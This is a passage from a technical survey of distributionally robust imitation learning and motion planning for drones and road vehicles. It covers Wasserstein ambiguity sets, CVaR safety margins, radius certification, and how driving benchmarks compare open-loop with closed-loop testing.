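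$$\sum_{j=0}^{p}\ \max_k\ \sup_{\nu}\ \mathbb E_{y\sim\nu}\,\lVert\partial^j\hat\pi(y)-\partial^j\pi^*(y)\rVert$$

where $\nu$ ranges over the ball around the expert's state at step $k$. The learned policy therefore has to match the expert's actions and derivatives under the worst distribution of nearby states. With a radius of zero, this is TaSIL's own loss.

The controller's guarantee is centered on the learned policy's path, which is unknown before training. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan therefore center the balls on the expert's path and suggest enlarging the radius to cover the difference between the two paths.

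TaSIL already penalizes a wrong slope, so the ball mainly helps by adding a penalty for bending between recorded states. Suppose a learned lane policy matches the human's action and slope at the lane center but differs from the human by $x^2$ at an offset of $x$ meters. TaSIL's first-order loss at the center is zero. Within a radius of 0.1 m, the largest action error is 0.01 m and the largest slope error is 0.2, so the new loss is 0.21. TaSIL's theory covers such bending only by assuming a limit on the policies' second derivatives.

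Off the path, the loss uses actions extrapolated from the expert's derivatives. The extrapolation is exact for the human who corrects a tenth of any offset. For the driver with $u=-x^3$, a first-order extrapolation from the lane center predicts no correction. At an offset of 0.3 m, that driver would correct by 2.7 cm, but the loss would train the policy to do nothing. A larger radius makes such errors worse because the extrapolation reaches further.

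### The margin to an unsafe region

To keep the policy from copying unsafe behavior, Aboudonia and Hovakimyan add a penalty for predicted violations. They describe the safe region by $n$ linear limits, $c_j^\top x\le d_j$. From each recorded state, the nominal model predicts the next state $z$ under the learned policy. Training adds a penalty whenever $z$ fails to satisfy

$$c_j^\top z+\frac{\lVert c_j\rVert}{\sqrt{\delta/n}}\,\rho_L\ \le\ d_j$$

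where $\delta$ is the allowed risk. The middle term is the safety margin. It is the same worst-case CVaR formula as in the earlier lane example, with the risk divided equally among the limits.

Splitting a total risk of 5% equally between two limits gives each limit 2.5%. A radius of 0.02 then requires a margin of $0.02/\sqrt{0.025}\approx0.13$, and a radius of 0.1 requires 0.63. In the worst distribution for the 0.02 radius, 97.5% of cases stay at the predicted state and the other 2.5% move 0.13 toward the limit. The average squared movement is $0.025\times0.126^2\approx0.0004$, which equals $0.02^2$, the maximum for this radius.

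For the lane car, which must stay between two lane edges, the radius can be at most 13 cm at 5% risk and 1.9 cm at 0.1% risk.

The penalty encourages the policy to keep the margin but does not enforce it. Some violations may remain after training if removing them would make the imitation much worse. The prediction also extends only one step from states on the expert's path. If the expert flies along the boundary, the aircraft would have to move 0.13 m inward in one 0.1-second planning step, an average of 1.3 m/s, to meet the margin. The penalty then probably stays positive and pushes the policy away from the boundary. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan note that the penalty could cover several steps, or start from the worst-case states found during training.

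### The drone simulation

Aboudonia and Hovakimyan tested the method on a simulated 1 kg drone. The expert flies a horizontal circle of radius 0.8. The safe region is all points with both coordinates at most 0.8, so the circle touches both edges. A conventional controller steers the drone toward a target position, and the learned policy moves this target ten times a second. The policy is a network with two hidden layers of 32 units, trained on 10 demonstrations of 150 points each.

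The unknown disturbances are sums of sinusoids at 3 to 4 radians per second, with amplitudes of 0.02 to 0.025 in each horizontal direction. With the bandwidth of 5 used here, L1-DRAC leaves more than half of these disturbances uncorrected, so the policy has to allow for the remainder.

| Policy | Unknown disturbances | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TaSIL | No | Follows the circle but enters the unsafe region |
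| TaSIL | Yes | Departs from the circle and enters the unsafe region |
| TaSIL with L1-DRAC | Yes | Stays closer to the circle but enters the unsafe region |
| Robust and safe TaSIL with L1-DRAC | Yes | Follows the lower left of the circle and turns inside it near the unsafe region |

TaSIL enters the unsafe region even without disturbances, because the expert leaves no room for error. The last row shows that the new training can correct this, but not how much the worst-case imitation loss contributed, since the safety penalty alone might have produced the same detour. A run with ordinary TaSIL plus the penalty would separate their effects.

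Aboudonia and Hovakimyan plot trajectories but don't count violations, so readers can't compare the results with a chosen risk level. The restriction a larger radius imposes is easier to calculate. A margin of 0.13 rules out 36% of the expert's circle, and a margin of 0.63 rules out 68%, at which point the drone could hardly be said to imitate the expert.

### Planning around moving obstacles

Hakobyan and colleagues use the radius for planning. Their planner relies on model predictive control with a known linear model and a given reference path, and it learns nothing from demonstrations. It repeats four steps:

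1. Measure the robot's state and sample possible obstacle positions over the next 25 time steps.
2. Find the accelerations that keep the robot near the reference path while limiting the collision risk at every step.
3. Pass the first planned state and command to a tracking controller.
4. Let L1-DRAC correct the tracking controller's commands a thousand times a second until the next plan is due.

The planner's ambiguity set contains joint distributions of the robot's and an obstacle's states. Its radius is $\rho_x+\rho_z$, where $\rho_x$ comes from the adaptive controller and $\rho_z$ from the number of obstacle samples, as a later section explains. This sum is cautious, because for the order-2 distance and independent obstacles a radius of $\sqrt{\rho_x^2+\rho_z^2}$ is enough. For example, radii of 0.03 and 0.04 would need a joint radius of 0.05 instead of 0.07.

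Under every distribution in the set, the collision probability must stay below a limit $\beta$. The planner can't check infinitely many distributions, but it can work out what an adversary would do. Moving a case from its nominal position into a collision costs the square of the distance $d$ to the nearest collision, multiplied by the case's probability. The adversary has a total budget of $\rho^2$, where $\rho$ now stands for the joint radius, and gets the most collisions by moving the closest cases first. It can push the collision probability above $\beta$ only if it can afford to move more than the closest fraction $\beta$ of cases. The plan is therefore acceptable if the average of $d^2$ over that fraction is at least $\rho^2/\beta$. In terms of CVaR, this is

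$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(-d^2)\ \le\ -\frac{\rho^2}{\beta}$$

CVaR is usually a cautious substitute for a limit on probability, but Hakobyan and colleagues prove that here the two conditions are equivalent.

If the nominal distribution is a single known position, every case has the same distance, and the condition becomes

$$d\ \ge\ \frac{\rho}{\sqrt\beta}$$

With a single limit, the drone's margin formula gives a required clearance of 0.18 for a radius of 0.04 and a risk of 5%. If the nominal positions vary, some may be closer than 0.18 as long as others are farther away. For example, the plan is acceptable if half of the closest 5% of cases are at a distance of 0.10 and the other half are at 0.25.

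The clearance must be larger if the obstacle's position is also uncertain, because the adversary can then move both the robot and the obstacle. If each moves half the gap, the sum of their squared displacements is half what it would be if one moved the whole way. The required clearance therefore grows by a factor of $\sqrt2$, from 0.18 to 0.25.

Hakobyan and colleagues estimate the CVaR from 40 samples, so the closest 5% consists of two samples, and another draw could give a noticeably different estimate. The estimate converges to the true value as the number of samples grows, but the theorem does not cover the error with 40 samples. The planner also applies the 5% limit to each obstacle separately, so with four obstacles the combined collision risk at one moment could be as high as 20%.

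### Failures over 100 runs

Hakobyan and colleagues simulated a robot moving in a plane among obstacles that moved at constant velocities, apart from random disturbances. They ran each combination of path and controller 100 times. A run failed if the robot hit an obstacle, the planner found no solution or the calculation became unstable. The Lissajous path in the table is a looping curve.

| Path | Radius used | Nominal robot | True robot without L1-DRAC | True robot with L1-DRAC |
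|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure-eight | 0.04 | 0% | 24% | 0% |
| Circle | 0.02 | 0% | 86% | 0% |
| Lissajous | 0.04 | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| Spiral | 0.04 | 2% | 44% | 1% |

A planner that allows for uncertain obstacles is not enough when the robot itself departs from its model. With L1-DRAC, the true robot failed about as rarely as the nominal one, and its tracking cost in successful runs was 7% to 20% higher. The paper's text reports no failures on any of the four paths, but its table lists a 1% failure rate for the spiral. The nominal robot also failed there, so model error may not be the cause.

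Zero failures in 100 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%. All the runs on a given path used the same radius, and none used a radius of zero, so the comparison shows the value of the adaptive controller but not whether planning with the ambiguity set made the robot safer.

### Planning the average path and its spread

In the covariance-steering paper, Gahlawat and colleagues plan how the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the nominal state should change between a given start and a given target. Each limit then needs two margins, one for the planned spread and one for the controller's radius. With $\varepsilon=\delta/n$ for the risk per limit,

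$$c^\top\mu+\kappa(\varepsilon)\sqrt{c^\top\Sigma c}+\frac{\lVert c\rVert}{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}\,\rho\ \le\ d$$

The factor $\kappa(\varepsilon)$ is the CVaR of a standard normal variable, about 2.3 for the worst 2.5% of cases. The table gives the margins for two limits, a planned spread of 10 cm and a radius of 2 cm:

| Total risk | Margin for the spread | Margin for the radius | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
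| 5% | 0.23 m | 0.13 m | 0.36 m |
| 1% | 0.29 m | 0.28 m | 0.57 m |
| 0.1% | 0.36 m | 0.89 m | 1.25 m |

At 0.1% risk, the total no longer fits into the lane car's 0.85 m. The margin for the radius grows so fast because the Wasserstein ball contains distributions with far more extreme cases than a normal distribution. A higher order of the Wasserstein distance would help. In Hakobyan and colleagues' formula, order $2p$ multiplies the radius by $\beta^{-1/(2p)}$ at risk level $\beta$. At 0.1% risk, this factor is about 32 for order 2 and 3.2 for order 6, though the certified radius also grows with the order.

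The plan counts known noise more than once, in the planned spread and again in $\rho$, which contains a constant for the same noise. Gahlawat and colleagues prove that the true system satisfies the CVaR limits at the planning steps, but they include no experiment.

### The certified radius and the radius used

Aboudonia and Hovakimyan state that their radius "is chosen empirically". Hakobyan and colleagues start from the certified value and then tune it "to balance conservatism and empirical performance". They publish the tuned radii but not the certified ones. If tuning reduced the radius, the true distribution may lie outside the planner's ambiguity set, and the safety theorem no longer applies, even if the robot never crashes. A certified radius of 0.2 instead of 0.04 would have raised the required clearance from 0.18 to 0.89, and the planner might have found no path.

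The drone's settings suggest that a certified radius would be large. The known noise has a strength of 0.1 in six of the 12 state variables. After one simulation step of 0.01 seconds, this noise alone puts the state about 0.024 from its predicted value. With two limits and a 5% risk, that distance requires a margin of 0.15. The certified radius would also have to cover the unknown disturbances and the noise that accumulates over later steps. The distance includes errors in velocity and rotation rate, although the safe region limits only position. A radius for position alone could be much smaller, but the theorem does not provide one.

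The proof by Aboudonia and Hovakimyan also needs a small correction. It bounds the squared Wasserstein distance but uses the result as $\rho_a$ without taking the square root. The bound still exists, but for a typical deviation of 0.1 the printed expression gives 0.01, so an engineer who used it would underestimate the radius tenfold.

The experiments show that both designs can work with a well-chosen radius, but not that the certified radius is small enough to use. To test that, researchers would have to calculate the certified radius from the assumed limits on the unknown terms, train or plan with that value, and compare that value with the distance measured over many runs.

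### When the planner finds no path

The safety guarantee of Hakobyan and colleagues applies only at steps where the planner finds a solution. They do not prove recursive feasibility, the property that if a solution exists now, one will exist at every later step. A robot may follow an acceptable plan into a gap between two obstacles, and the next samples may show the gap closing and leave the planner with no solution. The theorem then no longer guarantees safety, although the robot is already in the gap.

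This omission is serious for a car, which at 30 m/s travels 3 m in a tenth of a second even without a plan. A larger radius shrinks the set of acceptable paths, so the planner is more likely to find none. The published failure rates combine collisions with losses of feasibility, so they don't show how often this happened.

Hakobyan and colleagues suggest two remedies. The first is to require every plan to end in a set of states where a known backup controller can keep the robot safe under all distributions in the ambiguity set. The second is a separate procedure for steps where the planning problem has no solution. For example, a car could always keep a plan for stopping on the shoulder, but the proof would have to cover that maneuver too.

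### A radius that depends on the policy

When the radius is part of the training loss, the policy depends on the radius, but the certified radius also depends on the policy, because the L1-DRAC theorem uses the contraction rate and the size of the states under that policy. Gusts that move the lane car by 1 cm in 10 ms make it wander by about 7 cm if the policy contracts at 1 per second, but by 14 cm at 0.25 per second. A radius calculated for the first policy could be too small for the second. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan call this a "coupled co-design problem" and leave it to future work.

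The safety penalty moves the policy away from the expert near a boundary, which makes contraction under the learned policy even harder to ensure. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan acknowledge that this requirement needs more thorough analysis.

DRIP avoids the circularity by keeping the radius out of training. Hakobyan and colleagues avoid most of it by fixing the tracking controller in advance, so the contraction rate does not change with the plan, although the size of the nominal states still does. The covariance-steering theorem likewise assumes a known bound on the nominal state under the planner's own commands. That planner could enforce an order-2 bound directly because it controls both terms of the state's mean squared norm, $\lVert\mu\rVert^2+\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$.

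With a learned policy, engineers could search for a suitable radius by trial and error. They would train with a guessed radius, calculate the certified radius for the resulting policy, and accept the policy if the certified radius is no larger than the guess. If training with 0.10 m produced a policy with a certified radius of 0.13 m, they would train again with 0.13 m. They would accept the new policy if its certified radius were 0.12 m, but if it were 0.15 m they would have to train again, and no theorem guarantees that this process ends.

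In L1-DRAC, the designer chooses the radius before the filter's bandwidth and the sampling period. Engineers could therefore also derive the radius from the available space in the lane, train the policy with it, and then raise the bandwidth until the certificate holds for that policy. This works only if the nominal car contracts under the trained policy, the radius is above the minimum set by noise and different starting conditions, and the car's delays allow the necessary bandwidth.

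## Choosing the worst-case set for a road vehicle

The methods described so far take an ambiguity set as given, and the researchers who tested them mostly tuned its radius by hand. For a road vehicle, engineers have to decide what may vary, how to measure the variation, which distribution to center the set on and how large to make the radius. A set that leaves out icy roads gives no protection on ice, and one that is too large may leave the car without an acceptable path.

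### What may vary

The car's own dynamics vary with load, tire wear and grip, but a few physical parameters describe them, and most of these stay constant for a whole drive. The motion of other road users has many more dimensions, because each nearby car adds a position, a heading and a speed that change from second to second. Perception errors range from misjudging a cyclist's position by 20 cm to missing the cyclist altogether. The mix of places, seasons and weather affects how often each situation occurs, and a new city also brings situations that no recording contains.

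Recent driving benchmarks separate some of these sources of shift. *Shift & Drift* (2026) has one track with unfamiliar streets and dense crowds of pedestrians and cyclists, taken from aerial recordings, and another that adds noise to the car's actuators. *ControlledShifts* (2026), a benchmark for predicting other road users' paths, describes a scenario by its trajectories, its map and some information about the task, so a shift can come from the traffic or from the road itself.

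Separate sets are easier to justify than a single ball, which would need one distance that compares a wet road with a misjudged cyclist. With separate sets, the car and its neighbor each get their own margin. If the planner keeps the margins apart, the collision risk at any moment is at most the risk that the car leaves its margin plus the risk that its neighbor does.

### Matching the shape to the shift

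| Shape | What the adversary may do | Suitable driving case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein ball | Move cases by a limited average distance | A nearby car is somewhat off its predicted position | Allows a few very long, physically impossible moves |
| f-divergence ball | Change how often recorded cases occur | It rains on 30% of days instead of 10% | Excludes anything unrecorded |
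| Moment-based set | Choose any distribution with roughly the given mean and covariance | A supplier states only a sensor's bias and spread | Includes extreme tails, however much data there is |
| Finite list | Pick the worst of several groups or models | The car will serve a few known cities | Covers nothing beyond the listed entries and their mixtures |

A Wasserstein ball also needs a distance between cases, which again requires weighing heading against position. For other vehicles, *DR2-MPPI* (Beklaryan, Barseghyan and colleagues, 2026) adds the distance between two positions to the difference in heading multiplied by $r$, the distance from the vehicle's center to its farthest corner. For a car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide, $r$ is about 2.4 m, so a heading error of 0.1 radians counts as 0.24 m, roughly how far the rotation moves that corner. The paper proves that the clearance between two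 vehicles never changes by more than this combined distance, so a radius in meters gives a safety margin in meters. The sets for later prediction steps must separately cover the sideways drift that a wrong heading causes later.

Straight-line distance is not always the right choice. Two cars on either side of a median barrier may be 3 m apart, but neither can reach the other's position. For navigation tasks, Zhu and colleagues suggest measuring distance along feasible routes instead.

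Moment-based sets are quick to compute with but require large margins. For a single linear constraint with a 1% risk of violation, the margin is $\sqrt{0.99/0.01}\approx 9.9$ standard deviations, compared with 2.3 for a normal distribution. More data improves the estimate of the standard deviation but does not reduce the factor of 9.9. A Wasserstein ball around the data can shrink toward the true distribution as the data grow.

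Gracia, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances*, compared the two shapes for a simulated robot that had to get through a gap. The Wasserstein planner in the table starts with a quick, cautious safety check and decides as it goes when a slower, exact one is worth running. The figures show how often each planner found an acceptable path within five minutes:

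| Noise | Width of the gap | Two moment-based planners | Adaptive Wasserstein planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Gaussian | 0.3 | 0% | 100% |
| Gaussian | 0.18 | 0% | 97% |
| Non-Gaussian | 0.5 | 0% | 100% |
| Non-Gaussian | 0.3 | 0% | 33% |

In the last case, a Wasserstein planner that always ran the exact check did better, succeeding in 71% of runs. In the widest gap with Gaussian noise, the moment-based planners took about 0.02 seconds and the adaptive Wasserstein planner about 3 seconds. A moment-based set may therefore be good enough on an empty highway but not between parked cars.

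### A list of models as the set

Robust imitative planning, an early method for driving, uses a finite list of models. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, trained several networks on resampled versions of the same demonstrations. Each network $q_k$ estimates how likely the expert would be to take a path $y$ in a scene $x$. The planner chooses the path that solves

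$$\max_y\ \min_k\ \log q_k(y\mid x)$$

Suppose three networks give path A likelihoods of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and each gives path B 0.4. The average log-likelihood is slightly higher for A. The worst-case rule selects B because, under one network, the expert would be very unlikely to take A.

The team also built a benchmark, CARNOVEL, in the driving simulator CARLA. The networks learned from a rule-based autopilot in one simulated town and then had to handle kinds of road that the town lacked. The table gives the percentage of drives that reached the destination without an infraction:

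| Planner | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| Most optimistic model | 69% | 75% | 6% |
| Average over models | 84% | 98% | 38% |
| Worst-case model | 87% | 88% | 42% |

Worst-case planning clearly beat the single model in roundabouts, but overall it did no better than averaging across models. The standard errors were 6 to 14 percentage points, so the differences between worst-case planning and averaging could be due to chance. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from using several models.

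The car still failed in most roundabouts. All the networks had learned from the same town, so they probably shared many mistakes. Taking the worst case over the networks covers only errors on which they disagree. Filos and colleagues also asked the expert for help when the networks disagreed strongly, and these demonstrations raised the success rate on the hardest tasks.

### Where to put the center

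Recorded drives are the obvious center for the worst-case set because they contain real behavior, but they include few dangerous situations. A simulator can produce any number of those, but if the set is centered on simulated traffic, its radius has to cover the simulator's errors. If the simulated traffic is 0.10 m from real traffic in Wasserstein distance, the radius has to be at least 0.10 m, however many runs the engineers simulate.

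A center that follows current conditions can allow a much smaller radius. Suppose pedestrians in dense crowds end up on average 0.5 m from where they would be in light traffic. A fixed center halfway between the two needs a radius of at least 0.25 m, which requires a clearance of 1.1 m at 5% risk with an order-2 ball. If a model adjusts the center to the traffic density and errs by 0.05 m, the clearance falls to 0.22 m.

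Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) designed a planner on this principle in *When Environments Shift*. They train a diffusion model, which generates data by gradually removing noise, to produce the motion of other road users for a given traffic density. During the drive, the car measures the density, generates matching synthetic data and uses it to decide how much room to leave. A robust correction covers the remaining difference between the generated and real distributions.

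A model can adjust for a change in driving conditions only if the measured quantity reflects it. A model given only traffic density will not adjust for a city where drivers routinely run yellow lights, so the radius of the worst-case set would have to be large enough to cover that habit.

A generative model can also define the distance. Wen and Yang describe an earlier method, DRAGEN, that places the Wasserstein ball in a generative model's latent space, the space of short codes from which the model produces scenes. The adversary is meant to turn one plausible scene into another, but whether it does depends on how well the model has learned what is plausible.

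### How much data a small radius takes

The standard way to calculate a radius from data is to use a concentration bound, which gives an upper limit on how far a sample is likely to be from the distribution that produced it. The most widely used bounds, from *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure* (Fournier and Guillin, 2013), depend strongly on the number of dimensions $d$.

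The reason is that if we divide a cube of possible states into as many equal cells as there are samples, many cells will stay empty, and their probability mass is about a cell's width from the nearest sample. As with a grid of training points, halving the width in ten dimensions takes $2^{10}=1{,}024$ times as many cells, and therefore as many samples. Two neighboring cars alone account for ten dimensions, since each has two position coordinates, a heading, a speed and a turning rate.

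For a Wasserstein distance of order $q$, with well-behaved tails and $N$ independent samples, the guaranteed radius shrinks like

$$N^{-1/d}\ \text{ if } q<d/2,\qquad N^{-1/(2q)}\ \text{ if } q>d/2$$

The second rate applies when the data fall into separate groups, such as wet and dry roads. A sample then gets the groups' proportions slightly wrong, and correcting them means moving mass a long way. Ignoring logarithms, halving the radius takes this many times as much data:

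| Dimensions | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 4,096 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 4,096 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| 20 | about 1 million | about 1 million | about 1 million |

Hakobyan and colleagues use such a bound for the obstacle part of their radius, but the exponent they print is too favorable. They give $\min(2p/n,\,1/2)$ for the distance of order $2p$ in $n$ dimensions, but in Fournier and Guillin's theorem this exponent belongs to the distance raised to the power $2p$. Taking the root gives $\min(1/n,\,1/(4p))$. For order 2 and ten dimensions, halving the radius therefore takes 1,024 times the data, not the 32 times implied by the printed formula. An engineer who used the printed formula with a large sample would get a radius that is too small. The bound also assumes tails lighter than Gaussian, although the simulated obstacles had Gaussian noise. Neither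 problem affects the published experiments, which used tuned radii.

Fournier and Guillin leave the constants in their bounds unspecified, so their theorem gives a rate but not a radius. Gracia and colleagues calculated a radius, but needed $10^8$ simulated trajectories. Such a large sample makes sense because they use an order-1 ball and evidently allow a collision probability of 1%, so the required clearance is 100 times the radius. A point-sized robot in the middle of a gap 0.3 wide has a clearance of 0.15 on each side, so the radius must be below 0.0015 even before allowing for any known noise. Gracia and colleagues report that, to their knowledge, every other sampling-based planner with Wasserstein sets treats the radius as a tuning parameter.

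Even $10^8$ samples would not be enough when there are many dimensions. Before constants and logarithms, the rate gives about 0.0001 in two dimensions, 0.01 in four and 0.1 in eight. Gracia and colleagues therefore use separate low-dimensional sets. For a drone with eight state variables, they learn one set for its two position coordinates and another for its two control inputs, then add the two worst-case risks. A car could similarly have one set for its lateral offset and another for the gap to the vehicle ahead. However, separate sets don't capture how likely combinations are, such as a small gap with a large offset.

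Regularities in traffic also reduce the amount of data needed. Dedecker, Fischer and Michel (2026), in *Concentration of the empirical measure in Wasserstein distance*, show that the relevant dimension is that of the region where the data lie. Cars mostly follow lanes, so their positions are close to a set of curves. If ten recorded numbers effectively vary in only four ways, halving an order-2 radius takes about 16 times the data instead of 1,024 times.

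These bounds assume independent samples, but consecutive video frames are not independent. A camera that records ten frames a second produces $10^8$ frames in about 2,800 hours, which is perhaps a few thousand separate drives. Fournier and Guillin extend their bounds on the average distance to some dependent sequences, but they do not extend their high-confidence bounds.

### Allowing for a change of conditions

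A concentration bound only shows how well the data represent the conditions in which engineers collected them. With unlimited driving data from Phoenix, the radius shrinks to zero around the Phoenix distribution, so the bound gives no guarantee for a car in Boston. Beklaryan and colleagues therefore suggest adding two radii, one for limited sampling and one for the prediction model's errors, which engineers would estimate from held-out data.

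The bootstrap, a standard resampling method, can estimate the first part. Engineers draw new data sets from the recorded drives, with replacement, and measure how far each is from the original. They should resample whole drives, because frames from one drive resemble each other. But a resampled data set contains no road that the original lacks, so the bootstrap can't estimate the effect of a new city.

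Engineers can choose the radius of the worst-case set by cross-validation if they hold out entire cities or seasons. They train a policy with each of several radii and keep the radius whose policy performs best on the held-out city. Because this selects for performance, the chosen set may not contain the held-out city's distribution, and a guarantee for every distribution in the set would then not cover that city.

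Measuring the shift itself is more direct. If rain rises from 10% to 30% of driving, the total variation distance is 0.2 and the KL divergence from the old mix is about 0.15. Engineers can therefore use weather records to choose the radius of an f-divergence set. For a Wasserstein set, they can fix a center and measure its distance to the data from each of several other cities.

The number of cities then matters more than the number of kilometers. If the radius is the largest distance among five cities, and a sixth city is like a random draw from the same population, the sixth has a one-in-six chance of being farther away than all the others. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 19 cities. The distances should also involve only a few features, such as speed and following distance, because in ten dimensions even two samples of 1,000 drives from the same city would typically look far apart.

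### Conformal calibration

Conformal prediction avoids the cost of dimension by reducing each run to one number. In the version by Rahaman and colleagues, the calculation has three steps:

1. Predict the other road users' motion in each of $K$ calibration runs.
2. Record the run's score, which is the largest scaled prediction error over all times, prediction steps and road users.
3. Sort the scores and use the one at position $(K+1)(1-\delta)$, rounded up, to set the size of the safety regions.

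With 99 runs and an allowed failure probability $\delta$ of 5%, this is the 95th smallest score. If the new run comes from the same distribution, the probability that all its errors stay within the regions is at least 95%. This guarantee covers the whole run, whereas the bounds in earlier sections cover each moment separately.

To allow for a shift, Rahaman and colleagues place an ambiguity set around the distribution of scores. One option is an f-divergence set. Another is a Lévy-Prokhorov set with radii $\varepsilon$ and $\rho$, which lets every score rise by up to $\varepsilon$ and a fraction $\rho$ of runs change arbitrarily. With $\rho=2\%$, the planner would add $\varepsilon$ to roughly the 97th smallest score. If $\rho$ reached 5%, no finite region would be large enough.

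In ORCA, a simulator of moving crowds, the method kept the required level of safety under several shifts, while an earlier conformal planner without the correction had more violations. The correction helped even when the synthetic data were close to the real distribution. Engineers still have to justify $\varepsilon$ and $\rho$, but comparing two distributions of a single number takes far less data than comparing distributions of whole traffic scenes.

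Guarantees against rare failures still require many runs. With fewer than 19 calibration runs, no score is high enough for a 5% guarantee, and a one-in-a-million guarantee takes 999,999 independent runs. A diffusion model can easily generate that many, but $\rho$ must then be below one in a million, which nobody could confirm from a few thousand real drives.

### A tuned radius in a roundabout

The most detailed recent driving test is the roundabout simulation by Beklaryan and colleagues. A small vehicle, 0.8 m long, had to get through traffic that followed prerecorded paths and did not react to it. The planner received new observations only every 0.4 seconds and represented each neighbor's future position by ten samples. It tried 1,200 random variations of its planned commands and combined them, giving more weight to those with a low cost.

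The planner measured risk by the CVaR for the worst 5% of cases, which is the worst sample when there are only ten. It then added a correction for an order-1 Wasserstein ball. The team tried a range of radii and selected 0.094 m, which adds $0.094/0.05=1.88$ m of clearance, more than two vehicle lengths.

| Planner | Collisions in 100 runs | Average smallest clearance | Cost of successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
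| Older risk-aware planner, no margin | 52 | −0.03 m | 6.66 |
| Older risk-aware planner, fixed 1.88 m margin | 0 | 1.98 m | 9.95 |
| DR2-MPPI, radius 0 | 67 | −0.05 m | 6.81 |
| DR2-MPPI, radius 0.094 m | 0 | 0.77 m | 7.29 |

The correction prevented the collisions, since the new planner without it collided more often than the old one. A fixed margin of the same size also prevented every collision. The two are mathematically equivalent here because the correction adds the same distance to every candidate path. The new planner's lower cost came from how it penalizes risk, which lets it go below the margin when the alternative is worse. The Wasserstein ball would be more useful if its radius came from measured prediction errors, because it would then justify the figure of 1.88 m. Beklaryan and colleagues say that their radii carry no statistical guarantee.

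A tuned radius may also not transfer from simulation to real vehicles. In a simulation with small drones, the same team used a radius of 0.0015 m. On real drones flying a similar course, they used 0.0085 m, almost six times as large.

### One-in-a-million risks

All the driving and robot experiments above use risk levels of 1% or more. A road vehicle needs far lower ones. At ten planning steps a second, even a risk of one in a million per step would allow a collision about every 28 hours of driving.

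The required clearance is the radius divided by the risk raised to the power of one over the order. For a radius of 0.04 m, as in the tests by Hakobyan and colleagues, this gives:

| Risk at one moment | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.8 m | 0.18 m | 0.07 m |
| 0.1% | 40 m | 1.3 m | 0.13 m |
| One in a million | 40 km | 40 m | 0.40 m |

An order-2 Wasserstein ball with a radius of 4 cm lets the adversary move one case in a million by 40 m, and no car can keep that far from everything around it.

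A higher order reduces the required clearance but usually requires a larger radius. Suppose the true deviations follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4 cm around a single predicted position. Moving from order 2 to order 6 increases the radius from 4 cm to 6.3 cm but reduces the required clearance from 40 m to 0.63 m. If engineers knew the distribution was normal, a clearance of 0.19 m would be enough for a limit on one side.

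The order-6 radius is hard to establish because it depends on the sixth moment of the deviations, and rare large errors that a data set may not contain can dominate that moment. The amount of data needed also rises steeply with the order, as the earlier table shows. L1-DRAC gives a radius without samples, but its bound may grow with the square of the order. Going from order 2 to order 6 could then raise the radius from 4 cm to 36 cm and the clearance to 3.6 m, which is still far below 40 m.

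Physical limits can also exclude impossible moves. Suppose the prediction assumes constant velocity, and no nearby car can brake, accelerate or swerve harder than 8 m/s². Over the 0.8-second horizon of the roundabout test, a car can then be at most $\tfrac12\times8\times0.8^2\approx2.6$ m from its predicted position. When this limit is combined with the order-2 ball of 0.04 m, the clearance needed is about 2.6 m for any risk below about one in 4,000.

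This works only over short times. After three seconds, the same car can be 36 m from its predicted position, which is nearly as far as the earlier 40 m. To plan further ahead, engineers have to make assumptions about behavior, such as that oncoming drivers stay on their side of the road, and then allow for the drivers who don't.

The operational design domain can tighten these limits. A shuttle that runs only on dry city streets below 40 km/h needs a set that covers a narrower range of grip and speed than a highway car's. The narrower set is justified only if the shuttle can recognize that it has left the domain and then stop safely, because the set does not cover an unexpected patch of ice.

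Physical limits on motion do not help with objects the car fails to detect. If the perception system misses one pedestrian in 10,000, no amount of clearance around the pedestrians it detects can reduce the risk of hitting the ones it misses. Engineers would have to measure the rate of missed detections separately and include it in the total risk.

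## Testing a driving policy under shifted distributions

None of the road-vehicle experiments described so far came with a certified bound, so the evidence on how driving policies cope with distribution shift comes from tests. The conclusions a test can support depend mainly on where its scenarios come from and whether it is closed-loop.

### Prediction error and closed-loop driving

The easiest test to run is an open-loop test, which compares the path a policy plans with the path a human drove in the same recording. The recording doesn't change in response to the policy, so the test can't reveal compounding errors.

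*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for methods with both a path error on recorded drives and a closed-loop driving score. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle.

| Method | Average path error | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
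| UniAD | 0.73 m | 37.7 |
| Hydra-MDP | 0.82 m | 52.8 |
| VAD | 0.91 m | 39.4 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 0.92 m | 65.9 |
| ThinkTwice | 0.95 m | 39.9 |
| DriveAdapter | 1.01 m | 42.9 |
| TCP | 1.70 m | 23.6 |

The scores do not fall steadily from top to bottom, as they would if path error were a good guide. UniAD has the smallest error but the second-lowest score. Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36, where −1 would mean that a smaller error always goes with a higher score, but the published figures give about −0.14. With only seven methods, neither value differs reliably from zero.

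The NAVSIM benchmark offers a better open-loop measure. It simulates the planned path for four seconds and checks whether the car collides, leaves the road or makes too little progress. Across eight methods, the NAVSIM score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop score. The correlation was 0.83 for progress alone and only 0.45 for collision avoidance, probably because every method already scored at least 97.8 out of 100 on collisions. SafeDrive ranked third on NAVSIM but fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for slow driving, but they also write that the protocol behind these scores reports slow driving separately, so the cause remains unclear.

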